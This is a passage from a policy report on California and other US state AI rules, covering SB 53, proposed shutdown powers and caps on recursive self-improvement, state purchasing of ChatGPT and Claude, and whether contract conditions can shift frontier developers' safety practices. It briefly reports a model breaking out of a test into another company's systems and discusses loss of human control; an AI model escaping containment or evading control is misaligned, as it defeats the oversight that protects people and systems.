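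"All AI companies" is a much larger group than the frontier developers SB 53 covers. A standard that suits a company training the most powerful models could be very costly for a small firm that sells a transcription tool. The Legislature would have to decide whether to apply lighter standards to smaller companies or exempt them.

GovOps also recommended wider incident reporting and verified plans for containing risks, including a way for companies to shut down their own models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. Such an order could work well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers or those of a few cloud companies. It would do little about stolen copies or copies the developer had released for anyone to download, which is one reason the security of model weights matters. The Legislature would have to decide what counts as an emergency, who may declare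 one, and how quickly a company could challenge the order in court. A mistaken shutdown could cut off services that hospitals or state departments rely on.

The most novel recommendation is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. It was not among the four changes Newsom had asked GovOps to study. The concern is that people would no longer understand how new models work and would lose the ability to control them. Ziosi and colleagues also identify recursive self-improvement as a problem California will have to address, although SB 53 does not mention it. The closest existing duty is to submit the summary of risks from internal use, which gives Cal OES information but no power to intervene.

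A cap would be hard to write and enforce. AI already helps developers with coding and research, so the law would need to say how much human involvement is enough. Officials would also need access to work done entirely inside the companies. The proposal for verification throughout training would give them some of that access. Without it, they would have to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts of what they were doing.

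These recommendations would move California away from the approach Bailey defends, in which companies disclose information and the state learns from what they disclose. The case for this change has grown stronger since SB 53 passed, because a model has broken out of a test and into another company's systems. But a mandatory standard is only as good as the tests behind it, and California will not publish even the criteria for its verification organizations until spring 2027 unless GovOps finishes early.

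### How the two sets of rules connect

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act do not make compliance a condition of winning state contracts. California's standard GenAI contract terms date from February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. A developer could pay a penalty under SB 53 and still be allowed to sell to California's government.

The exclusions California's governor sought in N-5-26 would probably not change that, because a ruling that a developer failed to report a safety incident would not ordinarily be a finding that it had undermined privacy or civil liberties.

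SB 53 mentions government contracts once, in an exception. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract barred a developer from disclosing something that SB 53 required it to report, the contract would prevail. The exception does not cover contracts with California departments.

SB 53 may also limit what cities can require of AI vendors, because it overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city that passed an ordinance requiring its AI vendors to meet its own frontier safety standards might face a challenge, and would have to argue that it was only choosing what to buy. The provision covers only local governments, not state departments.

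The table below compares the two approaches, using California's rules as the main example of state purchasing.

| | Purchasing rules | Frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public body plans to buy a product that uses AI | A company trains, or starts to train, a model above 10^26 operations |
| Who is bound | The buying department and the company that signs the contract, often a reseller | The frontier developer, with most duties reserved for those with revenue above $500 million |
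| Object | The product sold | The model trained, including models used only inside the company |
| Content | Disclosure of GenAI, data protection, accuracy, bias, human review | Catastrophic risk, safety frameworks, security of model weights, incident reports |
| Verification | The department's own risk assessment, with review by CDT for riskier purchases | Mostly none in California and New York; annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
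| Sanction | Rejected bid, lost contract, possible exclusion from later contracts | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
| Durability | Mostly agency documents and executive orders, which a new governor can have changed | Statutes, which only the legislature can repeal, but which federal law could override |

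## How much revenue could a state withhold from a frontier developer?

Judging by published contracts, a state could withhold very little of a frontier developer's revenue. California's two public university systems together pay OpenAI about $14 million a year, which is less than 0.03% of the company's revenue. Even if all 50 states stopped buying from OpenAI at once, the company would probably lose less than 3% of its revenue at current prices. State contracts bring developers benefits beyond the payments, so a state may still win small concessions such as disclosure, but it is much less likely to change how a developer trains its models.

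### What states pay

The California State University (CSU) system signed a contract with OpenAI in early 2025 for ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities. According to Local News Matters' *CSU renews OpenAI ChatGPT contract* (2026), CSU paid $17 million for the first 18 months and will pay $13 million a year for the next three years. The contract covers more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff and is OpenAI's largest partnership with a higher education institution. The Orion's *Chatting it up with high priced bots* reports that CSU bought directly from OpenAI, and Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reports that there was no competitive bidding.

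Under the first contract, CSU paid about $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first six months and was due to pay another $15 million for 500,000 users in the following year, according to public records reported by LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet. The renewal is therefore about 13% cheaper than the last full year, but more expensive than the first contract's annual average over its 18 months.

The University of California pays far less. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports a $1.2 million agreement for all students and faculty, and Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) gives that as the annual price. According to Faisal's *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), the agreement runs for one year from December 1, 2026, and covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and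 staff. That is about $2 a year per person, compared with $24 at CSU. The products may differ in usage limits, but the gap suggests that OpenAI's prices depend heavily on how much it wants the customer.

Massachusetts is giving ChatGPT to nearly 40,000 executive-branch employees after a competitive procurement, Government Technology reports. The state buys through a reseller. In *Healey's OpenAI state contract and why it matters to you*, a critical newsletter post, electerika names Carahsoft as the winning bidder and objects that the competition took place under a contract Carahsoft already held. Hoodline's *Healey's ChatGPT Gamble Hands 40,000 State Workers an AI Sidekick* (2026) reports a starting price of $13 per user per month, which falls toward $9 as more employees join. Electerika puts the cost at about $4.3 million a year, which is consistent with 40,000 seats at $9; at $13, they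 would cost $6.2 million a year.

In its earlier offer to the state, *AI Assistant & Implementation Partner* (2025), OpenAI lowered the monthly price per seat from $13 for 10,000 seats to $7 for 40,000. Going from 30,000 seats to 40,000 would have added only $120,000 to the annual bill, or $1 a month for each extra employee.

In June 2026, California made an agreement with Anthropic that lets state departments, cities and counties buy Claude at half price per seat, with free training and technical help (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership*, 2026). The governor's office gave no total value, and spending will depend on how many seats public bodies buy. If 100,000 employees had seats at $10 a month, for example, the state would pay $12 million a year.

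| Buyer | Product and seller | People covered | Term | Price per year | Price per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSU, first contract | ChatGPT Edu, from OpenAI | 40,000, then 500,000 | January 2025 to June 2026 | $11.3 million on average | $30 in the last 12 months |
| CSU, renewal | ChatGPT Edu, from OpenAI | 533,000 | Three years from July 2026 | $13 million | $24 |
| University of California | ChatGPT Edu and the coding tool Codex, from OpenAI | 565,000 | One year from December 2026 | $1.2 million | $2 |
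| Massachusetts | ChatGPT, through Carahsoft | Nearly 40,000 | Three years from early 2026 | About $4.3 million | $108, at $9 a month |
| California departments and local governments | Claude, from Anthropic through a state portal | Depends on orders | Not announced | Not announced | Half the usual seat price |

OpenAI's three current contracts in the table come to about $18.5 million a year. Any sales to states through the NASPO contracts or the federal schedule would add to that.

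### One contract against a developer's revenue

OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. A run rate is an informal measure that projects revenue from a short period over a full year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Its actual revenue over the previous 12 months could be quite different.

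Anthropic is larger by this measure. Its run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). However, Anthropic warned in its filing that growth might slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). Its actual third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized.

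Google's AI revenue is harder to separate because the company sells its Gemini models alongside advertising, cloud computing and office software. Its parent, Alphabet, had total revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, seven times OpenAI's current rate.

CSU's first contract works out as follows:

- $17 million ÷ 1.5 years = $11.3 million a year
- $11.3 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.023% of OpenAI's revenue

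The renewal is worth $13 million a year, or 0.026% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its current rate. OpenAI takes in that much in less than two and a half hours. A contract of the same size would be about 0.004% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue.

A contract's share of revenue also shrinks as the developer grows. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). If a customer had spent the same amount in both quarters, its share of Anthropic's revenue would have fallen to about a twelfth of what it was.

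### An upper bound for all 50 states

States could withhold more if they acted together. A rough upper bound needs four assumptions, each chosen to make the states look powerful:

1. All 50 states and their public universities together spend $100 billion a year on technology.
2. They spend 5% of that, or $5 billion, on frontier models.
3. All of the $5 billion goes to one developer.
4. Every state stops buying at the same time, and no agency keeps the product through another seller.

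A $5 billion loss would be serious for either company, equal to 10% of OpenAI's revenue or about 6% of Anthropic's. But $5 billion is about 270 times what OpenAI receives from its three contracts in the table. If three developers shared the spending equally, each could lose about $1.7 billion, which is 3.3% of OpenAI's revenue and 2% of Anthropic's. California alone, with perhaps an eighth of the total spending, could withhold about $200 million from each developer.

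An estimate based on headcount instead of budgets is lower. Suppose the states bought a $13-a-month seat for each of 5.5 million employees, including university staff, and paid CSU's rate of $24 a year for each of 14 million students. They would spend about $1.2 billion a year. That is 2.4% of OpenAI's revenue if OpenAI made every sale, or 0.8% if it split the sales equally with two other developers.

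Seat prices leave out some spending. OpenAI's offer to Massachusetts charged for advanced features, such as agents that carry out tasks, through separate credits. A state that had agents working through its old software code all day could spend far more than its seat count suggests. State spending could move toward the higher estimate, but the developers' other revenue may well grow just as fast.

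### When would a developer accept a condition?

A developer that cares only about money should accept a purchasing condition if

**C < P + V**

where C is the cost of meeting the condition, P is the profit from the sale, and V is the sale's indirect value, all over the life of the contract.

P is much smaller than the contract price because the developer has to pay for the computing power its customers use. The difference one contract makes matters more here than OpenAI's overall losses, although the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report cited by Forlini. If serving CSU costs OpenAI half the contract price, the contract yields $6.5 million a year, or $19.5 million over three years. The University of California contract may yield nothing, because $2 a year doesn't pay for much use of a frontier model.

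Besides staff time, C includes the legal risk of signing a safety promise that turns out to be false, and the risk that accepting one state's condition may encourage other states to ask for the same thing. For a developer that already meets a high standard, C can be close to zero, and the developer might even welcome the condition if its rivals would find it expensive to meet.

The formula also assumes that the state will stop buying if the developer refuses. If the developer doubts this, the test becomes **C < q × (P + V)**, where q is the probability that the state would stop buying. If q is 10%, the CSU contract would justify spending only about $2 million plus a tenth of the indirect value to meet a condition.

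### The indirect value of a state customer

Large discounts are the best evidence that developers expect benefits from government sales beyond the payments. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year (*Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). A company that sells below cost presumably expects an indirect benefit at least as large as its loss. A state could deny the company that benefit by refusing the product, even if it were free.

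One benefit to the developer is a reference customer, a well-known buyer it can point to when it approaches others. According to Michigan Public, CSU's chancellor, Mildred García, said in 2025 that no other university system in the world was doing anything like its AI program "at this scale". Massachusetts officials describe their state as the first to provide an AI assistant across its workforce. That may help OpenAI in North Carolina and Pennsylvania, where governments have already run pilots. Each new reference customer adds less value as more states sign up, and the tenth adds much less than the first.

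University contracts can also create long-term users. About 47% of CSU's students and staff have activated their accounts, according to The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026). That is roughly 250,000 people. If 5% of them later paid for a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month, the consumer price LAist reported in 2025, OpenAI would receive $3 million, less than a quarter of what CSU pays in a year. Many of them might have become customers anyway, because 84% of students who answered a 2025 CSU survey already used ChatGPT.

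The value of a developer's standing with lawmakers is harder to estimate. California writes some of the most important laws for frontier developers, and a company whose product works well in state offices may find officials more willing to listen. Officials should not offer contracts in exchange for political support or trade lighter regulation for cheap software. But even without such a bargain, a developer could value officials' familiarity with its product.

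A government's opinion of a company can matter more than the contract itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, warns that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contract protections. California's agreement in June probably had some reputational value for Anthropic, because the state chose Claude while the federal government was treating the company as a supply chain risk, as The Next Web notes in *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026).

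A state that simply chose another chatbot would send a much weaker signal than the Pentagon's designation did, and other customers might assume the decision was about price. A public finding that a developer had failed a safety requirement would do more damage, but the state would need evidence for it.

### What weakens the threat to stop buying

States have so far used their buying power mainly to lower prices. In the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026), the department's director, Chris Given, said the state was using its "purchasing power" to get new tools "fast and for the best price". The governor's announcement of the Anthropic agreement lists discounts, training and technical help, but no new safety condition.

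A state that negotiates a lower price has less leverage to demand safety conditions, because each dollar off the price reduces the developer's profit and therefore the most it would spend to keep the customer. A state could offer to give up part of its discount in exchange for a safety commitment. For example, if CSU offered to pay $15 million a year again, OpenAI would gain $6 million over three years, enough to pay for a fairly serious outside evaluation. But university leaders would find this hard to defend while CSU faces $144 million in budget cuts.

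Resellers make it harder for a state to stop buying from a developer completely. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models. If a state ended its direct agreement with Anthropic, its departments could still use Claude through a cloud service they already had, and Anthropic would still receive some of the money. General software contracts can also include resellers. Massachusetts describes its statewide contract, which does, as covering "nearly all software available on the market". To withhold revenue effectively, a state would have to exclude the developer's model from every contract, including contracts for other companies' products that run on it.

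A state's own dependence on a product may be the biggest limit on how much revenue it could withhold. California uses Claude to scan and patch its software, support customer service at the Department of Motor Vehicles, and handle internal work for its Medicaid program. Cal OES, which receives Anthropic's incident reports under SB 53, also uses Claude for cyber defense. If California stopped buying Claude, these agencies would have to move their work to another system and retrain staff, and some might be slower to fix security flaws in the meantime. Anthropic could reasonably guess that officials would want to avoid this.

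A state's threat to withhold revenue is more believable when it has good alternatives. California's new purchasing portal could help by listing several AI tools side by side, but Claude was the first one available to all state agencies. The University of California and the state's community colleges are both discussing expanding their own AI systems to save money and avoid data security risks, according to LAist's *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). A university with its own system could give up ChatGPT more easily if that system were good enough for most of its work.

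A state has the most leverage before it signs or renews a contract, because afterwards the developer can insist on the existing terms. The University of California's next renewal is due in December 2027, Massachusetts's in early 2029 and CSU's in mid-2029. California's governor also doesn't fully control the largest contracts, because the two university systems there sign their own and the GenAI rules in the State Administrative Manual apply to executive-branch departments. Becerra could not add a safety condition to CSU's contract just by instructing DGS.

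### Cheap disclosure and costly changes to training

The table below applies the formula to four possible conditions over three years. The costs are illustrative assumptions. For a contract like CSU's, the developer's profit is $19.5 million. The last column divides the estimate based on state employees and students equally among three developers, which gives each about $400 million in sales a year and $600 million in profit over three years. Both columns assume that the states would certainly stop buying if the developer refused.

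| Condition | Assumed cost over three years | One contract like CSU's | All states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the state existing safety documents and test results | $100,000 | Accept | Accept |
| Pay for outside evaluations of major models and share the results | $5 million | Accept | Accept |
| Build and maintain a separate version for state customers | $30 million | Refuse, unless the indirect value exceeds $10.5 million | Accept |
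| Change training in a way that loses 1% of OpenAI's total sales | $750 million | Refuse | Refuse, unless the indirect value exceeds $150 million |

A condition that affects all of a developer's customers quickly becomes too expensive for the developer to accept. Losing 1% of sales would cost OpenAI $500 million in revenue a year, or $250 million in profit at the same 50% margin. If profit margins are similar across customers, OpenAI would lose money by keeping CSU's contract in exchange for a change that cost it more than 0.026% of its sales, unless the contract's indirect value is large. Developers also consider more than money, as Anthropic showed when it refused to drop its last restrictions on military use.

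Disclosure is at the other extreme. At a cost of $100,000, OpenAI should accept it even if it thought there was only a 1% chance that CSU would leave if it refused. But the state may learn little from the cheapest disclosures, since SB 53 already makes large developers publish much of this material.

States could get more from conditions that are somewhat more burdensome for the developer but add something new. A department could ask the developer for unpublished test results in confidence, prompt notice of any security incident involving the model it uses, or a warning before a major update. None of these would require the developer to change the model it sells to everyone else. A state could also ask for an outside evaluation, although the developer might refuse if it expected a bad result.

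States gain more by asking a developer for the same evaluation than by each asking for a different one, even if they have to settle for a test that none of them would have designed alone. A developer can pay for one evaluation and send the results to 20 states, so the cost hardly rises while the revenue at stake grows with each state. If each state wanted a different test, the developer would weigh the cost of each test against the much smaller revenue from that state alone.

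The same $13 million contract would give the state far more influence over a small company. The publisher of the benefits department's phone assistant, for example, might have $50 million in annual revenue, and the contract would be more than a quarter of that. The company might redesign its product to keep the state as a customer, but it could not change how a frontier developer trained the underlying model.

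## Do purchasing conditions change what vendors do?

In other fields, purchasing conditions have changed how companies behave, but no frontier developer is known to have changed how it trains, tests or secures a model because a US state asked. States have asked for very few such changes, and public bodies apply even their existing AI rules unevenly.

### California's inventory of high-risk systems

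California keeps completed vendor forms and risk assessments confidential, so it is hard to check directly whether departments follow the purchasing rules. An annual inventory required by a 2023 law, AB 302, provides some indirect evidence. For the inventory, CDT must ask state agencies about their high-risk automated decision systems, which assist or replace human judgment in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those on housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice. The law covers conventional software as well as GenAI, and systems that agencies build as well as those they buy.

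The California Department of Technology asked 204 agencies about high-risk systems for its first inventory. Of these, 198 replied, and none reported one (*High-Risk Automated Decision System*, 2025).

That result was wrong, or at least depended on a very narrow reading of the law. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the corrections department used COMPAS, a program that scores people in prison to help determine their needs. In late 2020, the state's employment department paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after using Thomson Reuters tools to give applicants fraud scores. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. Both departments told CDT they had no high-risk systems. Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing similar systems across state government would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with the state having none.

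Jonathan Porat, California's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies interpret the law for themselves and that the Department of Technology relies on their answers. Even when an agency has a contract for a system, he said, "we don't know how or if they're using it."

The California Department of Technology (CDT) followed up more thoroughly for its next inventory. In the *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), four agencies reported six systems in use, one in development and one discontinued trial. Three of the six belong to the corrections department, including COMPAS and a tool that predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. People with that tool's highest score cannot join two of the state's community reentry programs. California State University reported exam-monitoring software and a detector of AI-written work,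 and the employment department reported a Thomson Reuters fraud detection system. Agencies had used some of these systems for years, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), an article by CalMatters, so the longer list mainly reflects better reporting.

The follow-up may still have missed agencies that wrongly reported having no high-risk systems, because CDT describes meeting with agencies that had reported one, to confirm their answers. Six other agencies withdrew systems they had first reported, and each made that decision itself. Some withdrawals look reasonable, such as the Department of Finance's withdrawal of a tool for analyzing bills.

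CalMatters also noted that the second inventory omits the university system's ChatGPT contract and Poppy, a state assistant that uses Claude and other models to draft documents and research policy. Agencies may have been right to leave them out, because general-purpose chatbots don't fit AB 302's definition well. The law covers systems that produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. Newsom ordered a separate inventory of high-risk GenAI in 2023, but CDT refused to give CalMatters a copy in 2025. The state's chief information security officer called releasing it an unnecessary security risk.

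Like the inventory, the purchasing rules rely on self-reporting, which is a weakness. A department's own CIO rates the risk of the product the department wants to buy. Vendor disclosure and CDT's access to the risk assessments provide some extra protection. But the first inventory missed systems that journalists already knew about, despite a 97% response rate. A high completion rate for GenAI forms would not prove much either, unless someone checked the answers.

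### Weak oversight in other states

New York's first AI inventory was also incomplete. Only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies publicly reported AI that could directly affect the public, and several high-profile programs were missing, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). Vague rules may be part of the reason. The comptroller's 2025 audit found that the state's eight-page AI policy lacked detailed guidance and referred agencies to federal policies, Government Technology reported. The comptroller's office has also followed up on a 2023 audit of New York City, which has made progress on oversight but still has no complete inventory of its AI tools, according to City & State (2026).

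In Virginia, a state watchdog found unclear AI rules and no guidance on assessing risk (reported by Mirshahi, 2026, in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, found that states are quickly creating AI leadership roles but that many of these roles lack staff, funding and authority (reported by StateScoop, 2026, in *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge*).

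These failures matter for vendors because an agency that doesn't know which of its systems use AI cannot enforce any promises about them.

### How seven cities bought AI

The most detailed evidence on what happens during a purchase comes from cities. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on 23 hours of interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, recorded between December 2023 and June 2024. It compares the interviews with the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates. Most interviewees worked in information technology or innovation departments. Because the researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals, and the sample leans toward large cities, the study can identify problems but can't estimate how common they are.

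The main finding is that most AI reached the cities studied without a formal solicitation. Employees used free tools, accepted donated ones, bought cheap subscriptions on a government purchasing card, or joined a contract that another government had already negotiated. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. Cities let staff make small purchases freely because they treat price as a rough guide to risk, but price is a poor guide to the risks of AI. For example, an employee in one city used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the vendor.

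When a city bought AI in these ways, it often accepted the vendor's standard terms, so its own AI questionnaire and contract clauses had no effect. Vendors also added AI to software under existing contracts, and six of the 19 interviewees described struggling to turn off AI features in products their cities depended on.

California's requirements for a written solicitation and for reports of newly added GenAI address some of this. But when a department orders from a standing contract, an AI condition applies only if it is in that contract or the order.

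Cities that asked vendors questions often got no answer. Vendors cited intellectual property when they refused to complete AI FactSheets or respond to AI questions in a solicitation. Some would not tell cities whether they would train models on city data, or how accurate a system was for different demographic groups. When vendors answered, staff could not always interpret the answers. One privacy specialist said her department asked for statistical measures of performance but did not know what counted as good performance.

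A few cities rejected or dropped vendors' products. One required AI review before any purchase, and when a vendor told its IT director that basic performance information was "proprietary", she rejected the product. Another city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. In other cities, reviewers could not block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. A vendor has little reason to answer difficult questions if it expects to make the sale anyway.

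### What vendors write on a disclosure form

A standard form makes it easier for agencies to ask vendors for information but does not guarantee useful answers. Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the GovAI Coalition by October 2025, and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Vendors were fairly good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks for this. But 22 forms contained little or no relevant information about training data, and 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance.

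Vendors wrote little for several reasons. Some saw the form as marketing, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Others worried that competitors would read their answers there or obtain them through public records requests. Some could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and did not know how that company had trained it.

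None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees, so the study does not show how a frontier developer would respond. A frontier developer could at least answer questions about its own training data and tests, although it might have even more commercial reasons not to.

The forms were still useful for starting a conversation. One public employee said a vendor answered as best it could because it did not feel the city was trying to catch it out. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that governments use the forms for this purpose and rely on independent audits, trials or their own testing to judge quality.

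### Green buildings in California

If a government does apply a condition, the vendor might make the same change for its other customers, or other companies might copy it. The best-measured example comes from California, where some cities began in the 2000s to require new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard. About 90% of such purchasing rules specified LEED, a certification the nonprofit US Green Building Council launched in 1998.

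Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, asked whether private developers in those cities then registered more of their own buildings for LEED, though the rules did not apply to them. The cities that adopted these policies were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so the researchers matched cities on population and on the share of registered cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of environmental preferences. This gave them 26 cities with a policy and 180 similar cities without one. They left out the state's four largest cities because no comparable cities existed. They also matched cities that bordered an adopting city but had no policy of their own.

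| | Cities with a policy | Neighboring cities without one |
|---|---|---|
| Cities compared | 26, with 180 matched cities | 80, with 291 matched cities |
| Extra private LEED registrations for each year since adoption | 2.1 (30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Extra LEED-accredited professionals for each year since adoption | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |
| Result when each city is also compared with itself over time | Positive, but not statistically significant | Positive and statistically significant |

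Each percentage is the yearly gain as a share of the average city's total for 2001 to 2008. The effect in neighboring cities was small in absolute terms, about one extra building every seven years.

The last row of the table is a reason for some caution about the 30% figure. After controlling for each city's fixed characteristics, the researchers could no longer rule out that the policies had no effect in the cities that adopted them, though 26 cities is a small sample for such a test. Professionals in neighboring cities had also begun seeking accreditation faster than those in matched cities before the policies took effect, perhaps because public discussion had already started.

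Simcoe and Toffel think the policies worked by breaking a deadlock. Architects and contractors did not want to pay for LEED training until there was demand for it, and developers did not want to commit to LEED until enough trained people were available. When a city promised to build to the standard, architects and contractors had a reason to train, and they could then work for private developers and in nearby cities. Simcoe and Toffel also tested two other explanations. The effect was not larger in greener cities, as it should have been if the policies had mainly made people aware of LEED, and it was not smaller in large cities, as it should have been if they had mainly lowered suppliers' prices.

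Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying the result to markets where government buys little, where companies gain few direct benefits from the change, or where the standard is already mature. Construction was a favorable case because government accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, and other studies had found that certified buildings rented for 3% to 5% more. Simcoe and Toffel counted registrations and did not measure whether the buildings used less energy.

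### Accounting controls, emissions and research

Evidence from federal contractors suggests that conditions can also change how a whole company works. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a study of 4 million contracts worth around $1 trillion, found that government suppliers had better financial reporting than companies without government contracts. Part of the difference arose because suppliers improved their internal controls after they started selling to the government. Contract clauses on government monitoring and on certifying the accuracy of internal information contributed to the better reporting.

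This is encouraging for AI attestations, because a vendor's signature seems to have some value when the buyer also monitors the vendor. It also shows how a change can spread without anyone planning it, since a company that improves its accounting controls for one customer also produces more reliable accounts for its investors.

Federal purchasing rules on the environment also combine promises with monitoring. According to *Government procurement and corporate environmental policies*, a 1995 order required contractors to report releases of toxic chemicals throughout their contracts, and contracting officers must monitor compliance with environmental terms. *The Greener, the Better?* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida, 2024) found that winning green contracts under a federal program for sustainable products reduced the relative emissions of publicly traded companies. The program covers about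 a sixth of the federal procurement budget, so companies had a lot to gain by qualifying.

*It's Not Easy Being Green* (2026) finds that federal customers pay 18% to 43% more for green contracts than for comparable ones, and that the premium could be as high as 185% after correcting for sources of bias. Much of the premium reflects what companies invest to meet the green standard. A state that sets a serious safety condition should probably expect to pay part of the cost of meeting it.

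The effect can also weaken if the reward shrinks. In federal research contracting, companies put their own money into early research when they hoped to win lucrative production contracts. That effect has weakened as changes in procurement policy have increasingly separated research contracts from production contracts. An AI vendor might likewise invest in better testing to win a large contract, then lose interest if the test results don't affect renewal.

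### Would conditions spread through frontier AI?

These cases suggest that a condition spreads more easily when a company uses the same product or process for all its customers, a recognized standard exists, outsiders can see who meets it, and many buyers ask for the same thing. Frontier AI has the first advantage but largely lacks the other three.

A frontier developer sells much the same model to a state department, a bank and a student. If it made the model harder to misuse because California asked, everyone else would benefit immediately, whereas a property developer must decide about LEED for each building. But changing the model for every customer is expensive, so the frontier developer has a strong reason to meet a state's condition in a way that affects only that state. Many of California's current terms, such as the promise to keep state data out of training, allow this.

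By the time a state department issues a solicitation, the developer has usually trained the model, decided which dangerous capabilities to test for, and perhaps used the model inside the company for months. A condition on the finished product cannot change those decisions. A condition could affect the next model if it covered the developer's regular practices, such as how the company protects model weights or when it brings in outside evaluators. The study of financial reporting gives some reason to think this could work, because accounting controls are also a company-wide practice that exists before any particular sale. The finding may not carry over to AI, though, because accountants already had established methods for checking those controls.

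No comparable standard exists for severe AI risks. Kuehnert and colleagues note that agencies often rely on general certifications such as SOC 2, which covers how a company handles data, and that no equivalent covers how a model behaves. The NIST framework that several states cite does not set a minimum safety level for models. California's criteria for independent verification organizations could eventually fill part of this gap.

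The deadlock that Simcoe and Toffel describe may exist in AI evaluation too. Few organizations will hire and train expert evaluators without paying customers, and developers can reasonably object to mandatory evaluation when there are few qualified evaluators. If a group of states promised to buy only independently evaluated models, they would create some steady demand. But the comparison is imperfect, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and evaluators need their cooperation to examine unreleased models. Training more evaluators would not help much if developers refused them access.

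States could also choose the wrong standard. Simcoe and Toffel warn that government purchasing can lock a market into a particular certification, which is especially dangerous if companies designed the certification to prevent stricter regulation. Frontier developers know far more about testing their models than state buyers do, so they would probably strongly influence any early standard.

Publicity helped LEED spread because anyone could look up a registered project, and owners often displayed a plaque in the lobby. A bank or another state cannot learn from California's confidential AI disclosure forms, while the GovAI Coalition's public registry seems to make vendors more guarded. A certificate from an outside evaluator could avoid both problems because, like the plaque, it would show that a product had met a standard but would not reveal a company's secret methods.

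Smaller vendors may suffer most if states make different demands. ProMarket's *Green Public Procurement Was Supposed to Reduce Emissions. It's Also Reducing Competition* (2026) argues that when states set different environmental standards, large producers can spread compliance costs across many markets, while regional suppliers may have to withdraw. The federal Buy Clean initiative was partly meant to prevent this by giving states a common technical benchmark. Fifty different AI questionnaires would be a nuisance for a frontier developer but could drive out the small publisher of a phone assistant, which would leave states more dependent on the companies they were trying to influence.

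Even if states acted together, they would provide perhaps 3% of a frontier developer's revenue, a much smaller share than builders get from government.

### The missing example

No frontier developer is known to have changed its safety practices for a state customer. A documented case would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. California's agreement with Anthropic is the most obvious place to look for one, but the state announced no new safety condition with it.

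In the closest known example, Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use under pressure from the Pentagon. So a government customer can change a frontier developer's terms, at least for its own contract. But the Pentagon was offering a much larger agreement than any known state contract, and it was asking for fewer safeguards rather than more.

The lack of an example doesn't prove that states would fail if they tried. Most of the rules are less than three years old, and a developer could have made a change in a confidential negotiation. No state rule in force requires a vendor to have a frontier model evaluated for catastrophic risk before a sale, so no developer has had to choose between paying for that evaluation and losing the customer.

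## How far has federal preemption got, and does it spare state purchasing?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI laws. SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois acts are due to start on January 1. President Trump has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold money from states that keep them. Several federal proposals for preemption would let states keep setting rules for the AI they buy. But this exception doesn't cover the lawsuits or the funding conditions, and its wording differs between proposals in ways that matter if a state wants to set conditions on a developer's whole business.

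### The moratorium of 2025

The first and broadest attempt came in 2025, when the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing rules that specifically target AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). California could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed later, until 2035.

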